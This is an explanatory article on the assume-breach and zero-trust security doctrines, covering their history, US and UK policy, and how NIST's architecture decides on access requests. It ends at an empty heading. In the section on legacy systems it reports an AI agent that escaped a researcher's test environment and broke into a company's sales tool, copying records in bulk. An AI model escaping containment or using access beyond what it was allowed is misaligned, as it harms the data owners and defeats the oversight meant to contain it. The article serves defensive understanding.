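# Assume Breach and Zero Trust: How Far Security Practice Has Returned to Worst-Case Assumptions

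## What do "assume breach" and "zero trust" mean?

Assume breach and zero trust are computer security doctrines about what happens inside an organisation's network. Assume breach means designing and operating systems as if an attacker already controls something inside. Zero trust means giving no access request any trust based on where it comes from or who owns the device that sent it. The American and British governments now recommend both. The standard reference is *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), by Rose, Borchert and colleagues, which NIST, the US standards agency, issued as Special Publication 800-207.

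Both doctrines respond to an older approach, in which most organisations concentrated their defences at the network perimeter. This is the boundary between an organisation's own machines and the internet, usually made up of firewalls (devices that filter traffic). A person who got past the perimeter and signed in could reach a broad collection of files and services with few further checks. Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport where passengers go through one checkpoint, after which everyone in the terminal, including crew and staff, has the same level of trust. Grooten (2018), in *NCSC gives important advice on lateral movement*, likened the inside of many networks to an open-plan office.

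Any defence rests on a threat model, which is a description of the attackers a system must withstand and what they can do. Often nobody writes it down. The unwritten threat model behind perimeter security is roughly that attackers are outside, staff are inside, and a firewall is enough to keep them apart.

### From a laptop to the payroll

A hypothetical furniture wholesaler has 300 staff, one office and a good firewall. Its administrators have set up the internal network so that any machine can connect to any other.

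Ines, who works in sales, opens an attachment that looks like a supplier's invoice, and a hidden program starts on her laptop. The program connects out to the attacker's server, and the firewall allows the connection because it looks like ordinary staff web browsing. The attacker can now run commands on the laptop as Ines. This is a foothold, an attacker's first point of control inside an organisation. Some criminal groups specialise in getting footholds and pass them on to others who carry out the theft.

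The laptop holds little worth taking, so the attacker sends a connection request to every address on the office network. A couple of hundred machines respond, including a server named PAYROLL-DB. Ines's password does not work there. But a technician signed in to her laptop that morning to fix a printer problem, and Windows still holds the technician's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, in memory. The attacker copies the hash. Other Windows machines in the company accept it as proof of identity, so the attacker doesn't need the password.

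The technician's account has administrator rights on every PC in the building. The attacker uses it to sign in to the payroll clerk's PC, finds a saved login for the payroll database, and connects. Because the login is valid, the database returns the names, salaries and bank details of 300 people. Shortly before payday, the attacker changes 40 of the account numbers.

Everything after the first minute was lateral movement, which means spreading from a foothold to other machines and accounts. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' techniques, lists nine families of it. Its catalogue includes reusing a stolen hash and phishing colleagues from an account the attacker has taken over. MITRE notes that attackers who use legitimate credentials and the system's own tools may be harder to spot than those who install their own. Microsoft describes a route much like the one in the example,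 from a foothold to credentials in the machine's memory, then to more privileged accounts and finally to business data. Malware can also spread this way without a human directing it. Grooten recalls that WannaCry spread by itself through many organisations' networks by exploiting a flaw for which a patch existed.

The firewall was no help after that first minute, because the traffic ran between machines that were all behind it. The failures were in a series of small decisions about access. A salesperson's laptop has no legitimate reason to administer the payroll clerk's PC, but nothing on the network checked whether it should be allowed to.

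In security, the blast radius is how much an attacker can reach or damage from a given foothold. From Ines's laptop, it was the whole company. The usual way to reduce it is least privilege, which means giving each user, device or program only the access its task needs. If the technician's account had worked only on machines with an open repair ticket, and sales laptops had been able to reach only email, the order system and the customer list, the attacker would have left with only the customer list. The theft would still have hurt the wholesaler, but everyone would have been paid.

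Nineteen days after the attachment, several employees ask where their salaries went, and the company starts looking. That interval is the dwell time, which Google Cloud (2024) defines as the period an attacker is on a system from compromise to detection. Nineteen days is not unusual. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage cases the median was 122 days. Two weeks is ample time for an attacker, since Google Cloud (2024) reports that Mandiant's own red teams, who attack organisations with permission to test their defences, needed only five to seven days on average to reach their objectives. The dwell-time figures cover only intrusions that somebody noticed and asked Mandiant to investigate, so they exclude intruders who are still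 undetected.

Something similar to the wholesaler's story happened in 2022 to a large American operator of critical infrastructure, which had asked CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for a red team to simulate an attack. CISA (2023) described the organisation as having a mature cyber posture, and it had divided its network into segments, so it was much better prepared than a firm where every machine can reach every other. The team used spearphishing (emails tailored to their recipients) to take over two workstations at separate sites, and then a third machine. From there, CISA reported, it moved to a misconfigured server, captured the domain controller, which checks sign-ins across a Windows network, and used forged credentials to spread to machines at other sites.

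The team reached systems adjacent to the operator's most sensitive ones. According to OODA Loop's *CISA Releases Red Team Assessment on Critical Infrastructure*, it was kept out of one sensitive system by a prompt for a second proof of identity, a check deep inside the network at the system itself. A single exercise by skilled government staff doesn't show how often real criminals get this far, but it does make it hard to believe that only careless companies are exposed.

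### A premise and a set of rules

The US National Security Agency's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) defines assume breach as consciously operating and defending resources on the assumption that an adversary is already present in the environment. Microsoft calls it a mindset that guides investment, design and daily operations.

Some versions of this premise are stronger than others. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in a line Grooten quotes, told organisations to assume that an attacker with enough time and resources will eventually succeed, which is a forecast. The NSA goes further and says a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred", which is partly a claim about the present. An organisation can follow the working rule without accepting either claim, just as a shipbuilder can divide a hull into watertight compartments without thinking the ship is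 leaking.

Suppose the wholesaler suffers one intrusion every five years on average (an invented rate) and each lasts 14 days. An intruder is then present on 14 days out of 1,825, or 0.8% of the time. With the espionage figure of 122 days, it would be 6.7%. The true shares would probably be somewhat higher, because these durations are medians and a few intrusions last a year or more. So "an attacker is inside today" is false on nearly every day, while "an attacker will get inside within ten years" has about an 86% chance of being true if intrusions arrive independently. But the company cannot tell at the time which days an intruder is present, which is the reason to build as if one always were.

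Zero trust is a set of design rules. The shortest official version, in the NCSC's *Zero trust architecture design principles*, is to remove inherent trust in the network, assume the network is hostile, and verify each request against an access policy. Rose and colleagues also include least privilege in the definition and expand the rules into seven tenets. A zero trust architecture is an organisation's plan for applying those rules.

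The rules follow directly from the premise. A sign of good faith is useful only if attackers tend to lack it. If an attacker may already control a machine in the building, knowing that a request comes from inside doesn't help distinguish the attacker from anyone else. Knowing that the company owns the device doesn't help either, since Ines's laptop belonged to the company. *Zero Trust Cybersecurity* (Doehle, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), a report from a US national laboratory, argues that because a network breach is inevitable, no user or asset should have implicit trust.

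The NSA works through a case much like the wholesaler's. An attacker who has taken over a user's device can still sign in as that user from that device, and zero trust does nothing to prevent it. Zero trust limits what the attacker can do next. Access depends on the user's role, so Ines's account opens the order system and nothing in payroll. Network segmentation leaves the attacker fewer machines to find, and monitoring software may flag a sales laptop that suddenly tries every address. The NSA claims that this reduces the damage and speeds up detection, but it bases the claim on a worked scenario, not on measurements.

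An organisation can assume breach without adopting zero trust's access rules. Grooten recommends canaries, which are decoy documents or servers that send an alert when anyone opens them. The wholesaler could plant a fake salary spreadsheet on its wide-open network, change nothing else, and still be acting on the assumption that someone is already inside. Microsoft's full-time red team attacks the company's live infrastructure without warning the engineers, and a blue team of defenders has to notice the intrusion, work out its extent and evict the intruder. These drills test detection and response, and a company could run them on any network, even one with no internal access rules.

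An organization can also adopt the rules of zero trust without assuming breach, usually for practical reasons. Rose and colleagues describe zero trust as a response to remote staff, personally owned devices and cloud services, none of which sit inside a perimeter. A firm with no office has no perimeter to rely on, whatever it believes about intruders. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Zero Trust Architecture in MoJ Network Services* (2023) describes the technique as removing inherent trust in the network and continuously revalidating the user's identity, and the description doesn't mention attackers. Some buyers get neither the premise nor the rules. The NCSC has warned, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber guidance targets legacy trust in network access*, that many deployments of "zero trust network access" still treat network location as a primary indicator of trust.

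Official texts mostly bundle the two doctrines, which is why people often use the names interchangeably. The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) lists assume breach as one of three guiding principles of zero trust, next to "never trust, always verify" and "verify explicitly". Microsoft has a similar list of three, whose entry for assume breach opens with minimising the blast radius and segmenting access. Those are design rules that follow from the premise, and they have more or less replaced it. On a strict reading of such definitions, a firm that adopts the rules only because its staff work from home is not quite doing zero trust.

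It is still useful to distinguish assume breach from zero trust, because arguments for or against one do not carry over to the other. Someone who finds assume breach too pessimistic has not shown that zero trust rules waste money, and a firm that is pleased with its new sign-in system has not learned how many intruders there are.

The premise of assume breach seems to conflict with the advice of security economists, who study which defences are worth their price. They advise organisations to plan for realistic attackers, meaning the ones they are likely to face, with the tools and patience such attackers usually have. A furniture wholesaler would then plan mostly for criminals after quick money, and set its budget by how often they succeed and what they cost. Advocates of assume breach tell both the wholesaler and a defence ministry to plan as if a capable attacker were already inside. This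 looks like a worst-case assumption, which sets some power of the attacker to its maximum instead of its likely value. For planning purposes, the wholesaler's 0.8% becomes 100%. Either the two pieces of advice conflict, and one of them is wrong for most organisations, or footholds have become so easy to get that the worst case is also the realistic one on this point.

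## Why did defenders start assuming the attacker is inside?

The idea began as a complaint about firewalls and at first had little to do with intruders. In the summer of 2003, security chiefs from several large companies started meeting because business partners and remote staff needed to reach internal systems, and every arrangement that let them in put another hole in the perimeter. They founded the Jericho Forum in January 2004, at the initiative of David Lacey of the Royal Mail. They called the problem de-perimeterisation, a word from a 2001 paper by Jon Measham.

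Suppose the furniture wholesaler lets twelve suppliers check its stock levels, sends its drivers out with tablets, and pays an outside firm to service its warehouse machinery. Each of these needs an opening in the firewall. Thirteen other companies can now connect to the network, and the wholesaler doesn't know how well any of them looks after its computers. The firewall also has to let web pages and email through so that staff can work, and the worms and viruses of the period spread through both.

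The Forum proposed moving protection closer to the data, through encryption, secure protocols and sign-in checks at each system. In principle, a company that did this thoroughly could run its business directly on the open internet. A more cautious version, re-perimeterisation, kept network perimeters but drew them around small groups of servers. Until December 2008, only members that bought security products, not vendors, could stand for election to the Forum, whereas most later advocates of the idea had products or services to sell. The Forum declared success and closed in October 2013, and the UK government's 2025 cyber growth action plan credits it with laying the foundations for zero trust.

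A company could accept the Forum's whole argument and still believe, perhaps correctly, that its network had no attacker inside.

The US Defense Department was working on a related idea that it called the black core. In military usage, "black" traffic is encrypted, so a black core is a central network that carries only encrypted traffic, and someone who taps it learns little. In their NIST publication, Rose and colleagues describe the black core as a move from guarding a perimeter to securing individual transactions.

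### Intruders at well-defended organisations

A second reason emerged around 2009, when capable attackers were getting in anyway. Microsoft dates its assume-breach strategy to that year, though this is the company's own later account. iTnews' *How Microsoft uses wargames to fight attackers* reports how John Walton, who managed security for the Office 365 business, explained the strategy at a conference in Sydney. Walton believed that attackers had become more sophisticated and that a breach was inevitable. Most of the security budget went on prevention, and Walton concluded that the team had thought too little about what to do after a breach.

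Walton's group began with a tabletop exercise, in which staff from across the business talked through possible attacks, and then moved to live attacks. The red team looks for a way in, plants backdoors, collects passwords and moves around the company until it reaches what Walton called "the secrets". It records how long this takes as "mean time to pwnage", after gamers' slang for a crushing defeat. It steals only fake data and Microsoft's internal data, never customer data. The defenders, called the blue team, don't know whether the red team or a real attacker set off an alarm, so they treat every alarm as real until they can trace its source. If they notice nothing within a set time, the red team sets off an alarm on purpose so that they still get practice in responding.

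Afterwards, the attackers list what they did and the defenders list what they saw. Walton's first priority was to close the gaps between the two lists. Recovery could take hours or days, but months or years counted as failure. Microsoft later added a third team, the green team, to fix the systemic weaknesses behind high-risk problems.

These exercises gave the assumption a practical use that the Jericho Forum's papers had not. A company that works only on prevention learns how well it responds only when a real intruder gets in. Walton could measure the response every few months and report the result to management, including the fact that the red team had obtained all the company's customer data. The exercises also create a small group of insiders who are allowed to break into everything, and Walton admitted that the company had to be sure it could trust them. It checks their backgrounds and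 records everything they do.

Google came to a similar conclusion after attackers working from China broke into its corporate network in late 2009 and stole intellectual property. The theft, which Google disclosed in January 2010, was part of a campaign against many large companies that researchers named Operation Aurora. Google responded with BeyondCorp, a redesign of how its staff reach internal applications, which its engineers described in a series of articles between 2014 and 2018. BeyondCorp gives the office network no more trust than any outside network. An employee at headquarters goes through the same checks as one at home, and what they can open depends on who they are and on the state of their device.

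One of the engineers' first jobs was to record traffic on the existing network to learn what was normal. They found traffic that nobody expected and some that nobody had authorised. In the finished system, only devices managed by Google could get access, but using one was no longer enough by itself.

The NSA was also assuming breaches by late 2010, when Debora Plunkett, who ran the part of the agency that protects national security networks, told a public forum, "We have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in." Fox News reported that she also said the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed on the government's networks, and that the NSA had to assume none of the components of its systems were safe. At the same event Mike McConnell, a former NSA director, said that an outside inspection of major computer systems had found that adversaries had penetrated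 every one of consequence. His claim is hard to weigh because the report gives no details of the inspection, and by then he ran the intelligence business of Booz Allen Hamilton, a large contractor.

For these organisations, the assumption may have been closer to a best guess than a worst case. William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, had written that autumn that more than 100 foreign intelligence organisations were trying to break into American networks. With that many skilled attackers constantly trying, one had probably succeeded. Intruders had just broken into Google, and Microsoft's software ran in a large share of the world's offices. Walton said breaches would be a fact of life for other businesses too, but gave no figures for how often an ordinary business should expect one.

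### No more chewy centres

John Kindervag, an analyst at Forrester, a research firm that advises corporate managers, brought the idea to ordinary businesses. People generally trace the term zero trust to his report *No More Chewy Centers*, published on 14 September 2010. The title comes from an old saying in the trade that a network should be like an M&M, with a hard crunchy outside and a soft chewy centre. Kindervag objected that anyone who got through the shell could reach everything.

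The report's main example is Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of TeleData Communications in 1999 and 2000. The company supplied software for credit bureaus, and Cummings had access to its clients' passwords and subscription codes. Members of a Nigerian crime syndicate offered him $60 for each credit report. He left the job in 2000, but had already set up a laptop that the others used to download reports without his help until 2002. The credit bureaus never noticed. Ford Motor Credit, one of their customers, found the scheme when it looked into complaints from identity theft victims and bills for credit checks. According to the US government, the group stole about 30,000 identities and caused direct losses of at least $2.7 million, or roughly $90 each. Cummings got 14 years in prison.

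The Cummings case fits the M&M analogy poorly, because nobody broke through a perimeter or spread from machine to machine. For most of those two years, Cummings was not even an insider. The thieves were outsiders using passwords that still worked, and changing the passwords when Cummings left would probably have stopped them. The case supports the narrower conclusion that a valid login is weak evidence of who is using it, and that someone should monitor how valid logins are used.

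Kindervag then lists four pitfalls in the usual approach. The first is that firewalls came with one port labelled "trusted" and another labelled "untrusted", so whoever plugged in the cables had to decide which network to connect to each. After Cummings, it was no longer easy to justify treating the internal network as trusted.

The second is the motto "trust but verify", which security staff had borrowed from Ronald Reagan. Kindervag went back to the transcript of the 1987 ceremony where Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a nuclear treaty. Reagan recited the proverb, Gorbachev replied that he repeated it at every meeting, and people laughed. Kindervag thought both men knew that the treaty rested entirely on verification. Companies had relied on trust instead, because trusting people is easier than checking on them.

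Third, dishonest insiders often hold positions of trust. Cynthia Whitehead, a branch manager at the staffing firm Randstad, put more than a dozen former employees back on the payroll and collected their wages, about $300,000 over three years. Kindervag also lists 26 breaches by malicious insiders in the first half of 2010, but the list is weaker evidence than it looks. Nine entries give the number of people affected as zero, which may only mean that nobody knew, and one breach at Citigroup accounts for 96% of the reported total. The list also omits outside attacks, so it cannot show how much of the problem insiders caused.

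In the last and most philosophical pitfall, Kindervag argues that trust is a relation between people, while networks carry packets, the small units in which computers send data. A packet contains an address and some claims about its sender, but those claims may be forged, and nothing in the packet can reveal what the sender intends. Even a correct password proves less than it seems to, since someone can force its owner to reveal it at gunpoint.

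Kindervag's remedy has three parts. The first is to secure every connection the same way wherever it starts, treat all traffic as a threat until someone has verified it, and protect data on the internal network as carefully as data on the public internet. A footnote credits the Jericho Forum with first spreading the idea behind this. The second is least privilege, strictly enforced. Kindervag's example is the State Department employees who looked up presidential candidates' passport files in 2008, one of them out of "idle curiosity". Proper access control would have kept them from opening the files. The third is to inspect and log all traffic, inside the network as well as at its edge. Kindervag sums this up by reversing the motto to "verify and never trust".

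Kindervag doesn't distinguish the dishonest employee from the outsider who gets in. He gives the outsider much less space: a comparison with Russian sleeper agents whom the US had just expelled, a passing reference to the theft of card data from Heartland Payment Systems, and a case from the US military's Central Command, where a foreign intelligence agency's code had entered on a flash drive and spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems. The same confusion surrounded Plunkett's forum, which took place while WikiLeaks was publishing American diplomatic cables. The suspected source was an insider, the army private Chelsea Manning, but the warning at the forum was about foreign intruders.

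The distinction matters because defences work differently against each kind of attacker. Strong sign-in checks hinder an outsider with a stolen password, but they would not have stopped Whitehead, who was not pretending to be anyone else. Kindervag recommends telling staff that someone is watching the network, to reduce temptation. That might well have deterred a bored passport clerk, but a foreign intelligence service expects monitoring and plans around it. Least privilege helps against both outsiders and insiders, though unevenly. It keeps a hijacked sales account out of payroll, but it can't keep out a thief who needs payroll access to do their job.

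The two motives also rest on different assumptions. Planning for the dishonest employee means assuming that someone on staff is a thief. Planning for the intruder means assuming that an outsider already controls one of the company's machines, which can happen when one honest employee clicks a malicious link. In a firm of 300, the second assumption is much easier to believe. When governments took up the idea, they wrote mostly about the intruder.

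Kindervag presented zero trust, despite its severe name, as a flexible approach that companies could adopt gradually through upgrades they were already planning. In the report, he also promised that it would eventually lower costs, but gave no figures.

### From advice to policy

For ten years organisations could choose whether to follow this advice. In December 2020 investigators discovered the SolarWinds intrusion, in which Russian spies reached federal agencies through a software update. In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which gave every federal agency 60 days to write a plan for a zero trust architecture. The order's definition of zero trust used wording from the NSA's advice that February, which said that a breach is inevitable or has probably already happened.

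The White House budget office, OMB, filled in the details on 26 January 2022. Its *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) set civilian agencies the goal of reaching a shared baseline of early maturity by the end of September 2024, and said the rest would take several years. To show agencies where they stood, CISA had drafted a maturity model, which grades an organisation separately on identity, devices, networks, applications and data. The current version has four stages, from "traditional" to "optimal". The premise is the same for every agency, but an agency can be further along with its devices than with its data.

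The foreword to the Department of Defense's *DoD Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) begins, "Our adversaries are in our networks", stating as fact what Plunkett had called an assumption twelve years earlier. The department gave itself five years, according to Lopez (2022) in *DOD Releases Path to Cyber Security Through Zero Trust Architecture*. Its *ZT Execution Roadmap* aims to prevent an adversary's freedom of movement, a goal that concerns lateral movement and accepts that the adversary will be inside the network. The department divided the work into 152 activities, 91 of which make up the "target level" due in fiscal year 2027, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. The other 61 make up an advanced level, which SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent* puts at 2032.

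Britain has relied on persuasion. The NCSC's eight zero trust design principles, published in 2021, are guidance and set no deadline or number of activities to complete.

Most of the American structure is still in place in late 2026. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust* (2026), an audit for Congress dated 18 November, measures 22 civilian agencies against guidance from OMB and NIST, and many of its recommendations are for agencies to grade their systems on CISA's model. The grading covers high-value assets and high-impact systems, so the systems whose loss would do the most harm get the closest scrutiny. At least one department, Health and Human Services, tracks its many component agencies on CISA's scale instead of using a central plan, as Bracken (2026) reports in *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*. CISA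 is still adding to its guidance, most recently in June with a document on network security services, as Jamison (2026) noted in *CISA Issues Zero Trust Guide Supporting TIC 3.0 Adoption*.

On 23 January 2026 the Trump administration's OMB rescinded two memoranda that required software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes the stated reason, that the old rules had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Agencies are now to set their own requirements according to risk, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes as a move away from a standard, government-wide approach. The administration used the language of proportionate defence to withdraw these rules,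 but auditors still enforce the zero trust strategy, which came out of the same 2021 order.

Logging guidance seems to be changing in a similar way. OMB replaced older guidance in 2026, and *Shifting from Data Hoarding to Active Defense*, by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, presents the new memorandum as a turn away from collecting data for its own sake. If that description is fair, Kindervag's advice to log everything has lost some official support.

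The military programme has not changed its deadline. The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, issued an implementing memorandum in July 2025, and its official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, gives that memorandum an expiry date of 17 July 2026. In November, after that date, Harper (2026) still reported in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* that the target level was due by the end of fiscal 2027, and called the deadline self-imposed.

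The scope of zero trust is also growing. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025) described a planned second version of the Pentagon's strategy that would reach beyond office computing. SC Media listed weapons and operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, among the additions. Resnick's *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (2025) gave notional dates of 2030 and 2033 for operational technology. In April 2026, CISA, the Department of War and other agencies issued a guide to zero trust for operational technology.

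Kindervag, who now works for Illumio, a company that sells network segmentation, complains in Bernstein (2026), *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*, that government officials treat zero trust as a checklist when it is a strategy. "Checklist" is a fair description of 91 activities out of 152. The article was about a reported breach of Cloud One, an Air Force computing platform built on a zero trust architecture. Kindervag, speaking generally, said that "if a system that calls itself zero trust fails, it's a policy failure". Taken literally, that would mean no breach could count against zero trust itself, only against the people who wrote the access rules.

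## How does zero trust decide on a request, and what does it still trust?

Kindervag's argument that a breach of a zero trust system is a failure of policy assumes that the system follows its policy. The standard description of such a system is still the 2020 NIST publication by Rose and colleagues. They tell designers to assume that an attacker is present in the environment, and that a network the organisation owns is no more trustworthy than one it doesn't. They define zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". The definition doesn't require that anyone has actually broken in. Their stated aim is to minimise uncertainty in these decisions, though they say no design can eliminate it.

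They turn the definition into seven tenets, which in plain words are:

1. Everything that holds data or does computing counts as a resource to protect, and that can include an employee's own phone if it can reach company systems.
2. Every connection gets the same protection, wherever it starts.
3. The system grants access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the fewest privileges that will do the job.
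4. The rules take account of circumstances, such as the state of the device, the time of day and how the account has behaved before.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its devices and takes none of them to be safe.
6. The system checks identity and permission before it opens access, and keeps checking afterwards.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the rules.

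Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal, and their explanations are looser than the headings. The check for a session may have happened only "sometime recently". A second proof of identity is expected for "some or all" resources. Rechecking during a session should balance security, usability and cost. The tenets also don't apply to anonymous visitors to a public website, because an organisation can't impose its rules on them.

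### One request, step by step

Suppose the furniture wholesaler rebuilds its systems along these lines, and Tomasz, the payroll clerk, opens the payroll database. Rose and colleagues describe almost the same case, with a company laptop and a human resources database.

Three components handle the request. The policy engine decides whether to grant it, and the policy administrator carries out the decision. The policy enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection. At the wholesaler, the enforcement point has two parts, a small program on Tomasz's laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database.

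The program on Tomasz's laptop catches the request and sends it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine approves it and logs the decision. The administrator then sends the laptop and the gateway what they need to connect, such as an address and a session key. Until then, the laptop had no path to the database. The components exchange these messages on a control plane, a channel that ordinary machines on the network can't reach directly, while the payroll data travels separately.

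To reach its decision, the engine draws on five sources:

- The request itself shows what Tomasz wants to open, with which application and on which version of the operating system.
- A database of users holds Tomasz's role and privileges and the result of the sign-in checks.
- A database of devices holds the expected state of the laptop, which the engine compares with its state now.
- The payroll database has its own minimum requirements, written by the people responsible for the data and for the payroll process. They might demand a second proof of identity or refuse connections from abroad.
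- Threat intelligence, usually bought from outside, describes malware and attacks now in circulation.

The trust algorithm uses all this to grant or deny the request. In the simplest version, which Rose and colleagues call criteria-based, the owner of each resource lists conditions, and the engine grants access only if the request meets every one. A score-based algorithm adds up points and compares the total with a threshold for that resource.

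In an invented example, the wholesaler might give up to 40 points for a strong sign-in, 30 for a healthy device, 20 for normal behaviour and 10 for the usual time and place. Payroll requires more than 80 points and the staff calendar more than 50. On Tuesday morning Tomasz scores 100. On a Saturday night in a hotel, using a laptop that has missed an update, he might score 60, which is enough for the calendar but not payroll. The wholesaler can also respond to a low score by limiting access instead of refusing it, so that Tomasz could read a file but not change it.

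A score adapts better than a list, but it lets a strong result on one check make up for a weak result on another. If the payroll threshold were 65, a laptop that failed its device check completely would still get in when everything else was in order. The weights may also be a vendor's trade secret, in which case the wholesaler can't fully explain its own engine's decisions.

Algorithms also differ in whether they consider an account's history. A singular algorithm evaluates each request alone, which is fast but can miss an attacker who stays within the account's permissions. A contextual algorithm compares the request with the account's recent history. In Rose and colleagues' example, a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day, and the algorithm sends an alert if the number suddenly passes 100. They write that such an algorithm can also help against an attacker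 who stays close to the normal pattern, but their examples don't support this because they all involve someone who departs from it.

The system can reverse its decision while a session is under way. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft guide to building such systems from commercial products, describes a risk assessment that continues in real time for as long as access lasts. If monitoring finds malware on Tomasz's laptop at 10:40, the engine withdraws its approval and the administrator has the gateway close the connection, though this can't recover records that left before then. A time-out or a failed second sign-in also closes the connection, and the administrator can pause a session until the user proves their identity again.

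Rose and colleagues call the area behind each gateway an implicit trust zone, and compare it to an airport's boarding area. An enforcement point can't control what happens behind it, so the standard tells designers to place it as close to the resource as they can. In an airport, that would mean a checkpoint at every boarding gate. This often isn't possible. Some older databases can't communicate with a gateway of their own, so designers usually put one gateway in front of a whole group. If the wholesaler puts its stock system and six other old servers behind one gateway, an attacker who takes over the stock system can try to break into the other six without passing through the gateway.

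Starting up is also awkward because rules that look sensible on paper turn away people who need to work. Rose and colleagues suggest running new rules in a reporting-only mode at first, in which the system grants most requests and logs those it would have refused, so the rules are mostly not enforced during those weeks.

### Ines's laptop again

The attacker from the first example again controls Ines's laptop. This time, the wholesaler has put a gateway in front of every system, closed its PCs to connections from other machines, and limited technicians to PCs with an open repair ticket.

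| The attacker's move | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Run a program on Ines's laptop | Not hindered | Starting a program on the laptop involves no request to the policy engine. A device check may notice it later. |
| Search the office network for other machines | Stopped, where gateways exist | Systems behind a gateway don't answer until the engine has approved the caller. |
| Reuse the technician's password hash on Tomasz's PC | Stopped | There is no repair ticket, and a credential alone doesn't prove that the request comes from the technician's device. |
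| Log in to the payroll database | Stopped | The gateway refuses Ines's account before the database receives any password. |
| Email Tomasz a false invoice from Ines's account | Slowed | Ines may email colleagues, but the attacker now needs a second victim. |
| Copy the customer list | Not hindered, or slowed | Ines is entitled to open it. Only an unusual volume would stand out. |

The last row shows the limit of the method. The attacker is using Ines's account on her own laptop, in the office, during working hours, soon after she signed in properly, so the request scores 100 on the invented scale above.

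A contextual algorithm can only limit how fast an attacker steals data. If Ines normally opens 25 customer records a day and the alert goes off at 100, the attacker can take about 75 more every working day without setting it off. That adds up to about 750 records over 14 days, which Mandiant gives as the median dwell time. Over the 122 days of the median espionage case, it adds up to about 6,500, enough to cover the whole customer list of a firm with a few thousand customers.

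The false invoice to Tomasz matters more, because Tomasz can change bank details. Rose and colleagues concede that accounts with access to what an attacker wants become the main targets, and that someone who has both the credentials and the laptop of a human resources employee may still get into the employee database. A few lines later they write that the architecture "prevents any compromised accounts or assets from moving laterally". That claim is too strong, because MITRE's catalogue counts phishing a colleague from a hijacked account as lateral movement, and no access rule that lets Ines send email will stop it. A rule in the payroll process itself would protect the salaries, for instance that a second person must confirm every change of bank details by telephone.

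A 2021 intrusion at Microsoft closely resembles the example. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the US government set up to study major incidents, describes it in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft bought a networking company, Affirmed Networks, in 2020, and believes that a Chinese espionage group it calls Storm-0558 had already compromised an engineer's laptop there. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, which worked from that laptop. The group captured an authentication token, which a system issues after a successful sign-in, and replayed it to enter Microsoft's network as the engineer. It had access from April to August 2021. The fifth tenet, on the condition of devices, addresses this problem. The board cited Microsoft's failure to detect the compromised laptop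 before letting it connect as one reason it called the company's security culture inadequate.

The replay also assumes that the wholesaler has moved every system to the new design. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run old and new systems side by side indefinitely, and the old ones keep their weaknesses. WorkOS, which supplies sign-in services to other businesses, describes an example in its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*. It had moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger controls, but had not yet moved one sales tool. Anyone on the internet could reach that tool, and it accepted a predictable credential meant for software development. An AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment got in on 25 October. WorkOS noticed five days later, after the agent had copied records in bulk. The intrusion exposed only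 sales and customer support data, not the sign-in service that other companies depend on.

### What is left to trust

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts whose failure defeats its security. On the wholesaler's old network, this was in practice nearly every machine in the building. In the new design it is much smaller and consists mostly of the components that decide on requests.

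A company using zero trust must first trust the policy engine and policy administrator, since an attacker who controls them can approve any request. The engine relies on the identity provider, the system where staff sign in. When Ines signs in, the identity provider issues a token that contains her name and the time, and signs it with a secret key. Other systems check the signature instead of asking for a password, so anyone who steals the key can make a token for anyone on staff, including the managing director, and every system will accept it. The engine also relies on the software that manages the company's devices and reports on their health, and all these systems rely on the people who administer them.

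Rose and colleagues devote a section to threats against the architecture itself, beginning with threats to its decision process. An administrator with access to the engine's rules may change them without approval or by mistake. A compromised policy administrator component could open resources to an attacker's device. They recommend careful configuration, monitoring, and logging every change for audit. Elsewhere they ask designers to assume that an attacker has already succeeded, but they don't apply that assumption to the engine. The design still depends on keeping attackers out of the control plane, which is a small perimeter.

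Several of the other listed threats also come from concentration. If the engine goes offline because of an attack or a cloud provider's error, the whole organisation may stop working. An intruder who gets into the tool that stores the access rules can see which accounts are most worth stealing. A company may be tied to one supplier's data formats and unable to leave after a security failure. Software that helps run the system may sign in with a simple key where a person would need two proofs of identity, and an attacker might trick it into granting access.

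This concentration of trust is still worthwhile for the wholesaler. Suppose, with invented figures, that each account has a 2% chance of falling to an attacker in a given year, independently of the others. On the old network, any of 300 accounts would be enough for an attacker, and the chance that at least one falls is 99.8%. If only three administrators' accounts can open everything, the chance is about 6%. The real figure would be higher, because attackers will aim at those three. The calculation also leaves out attacks on the suppliers of the identity provider and the policy engine, which are much better targets than the wholesaler because they have thousands of other customers.

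### Attacks on the core

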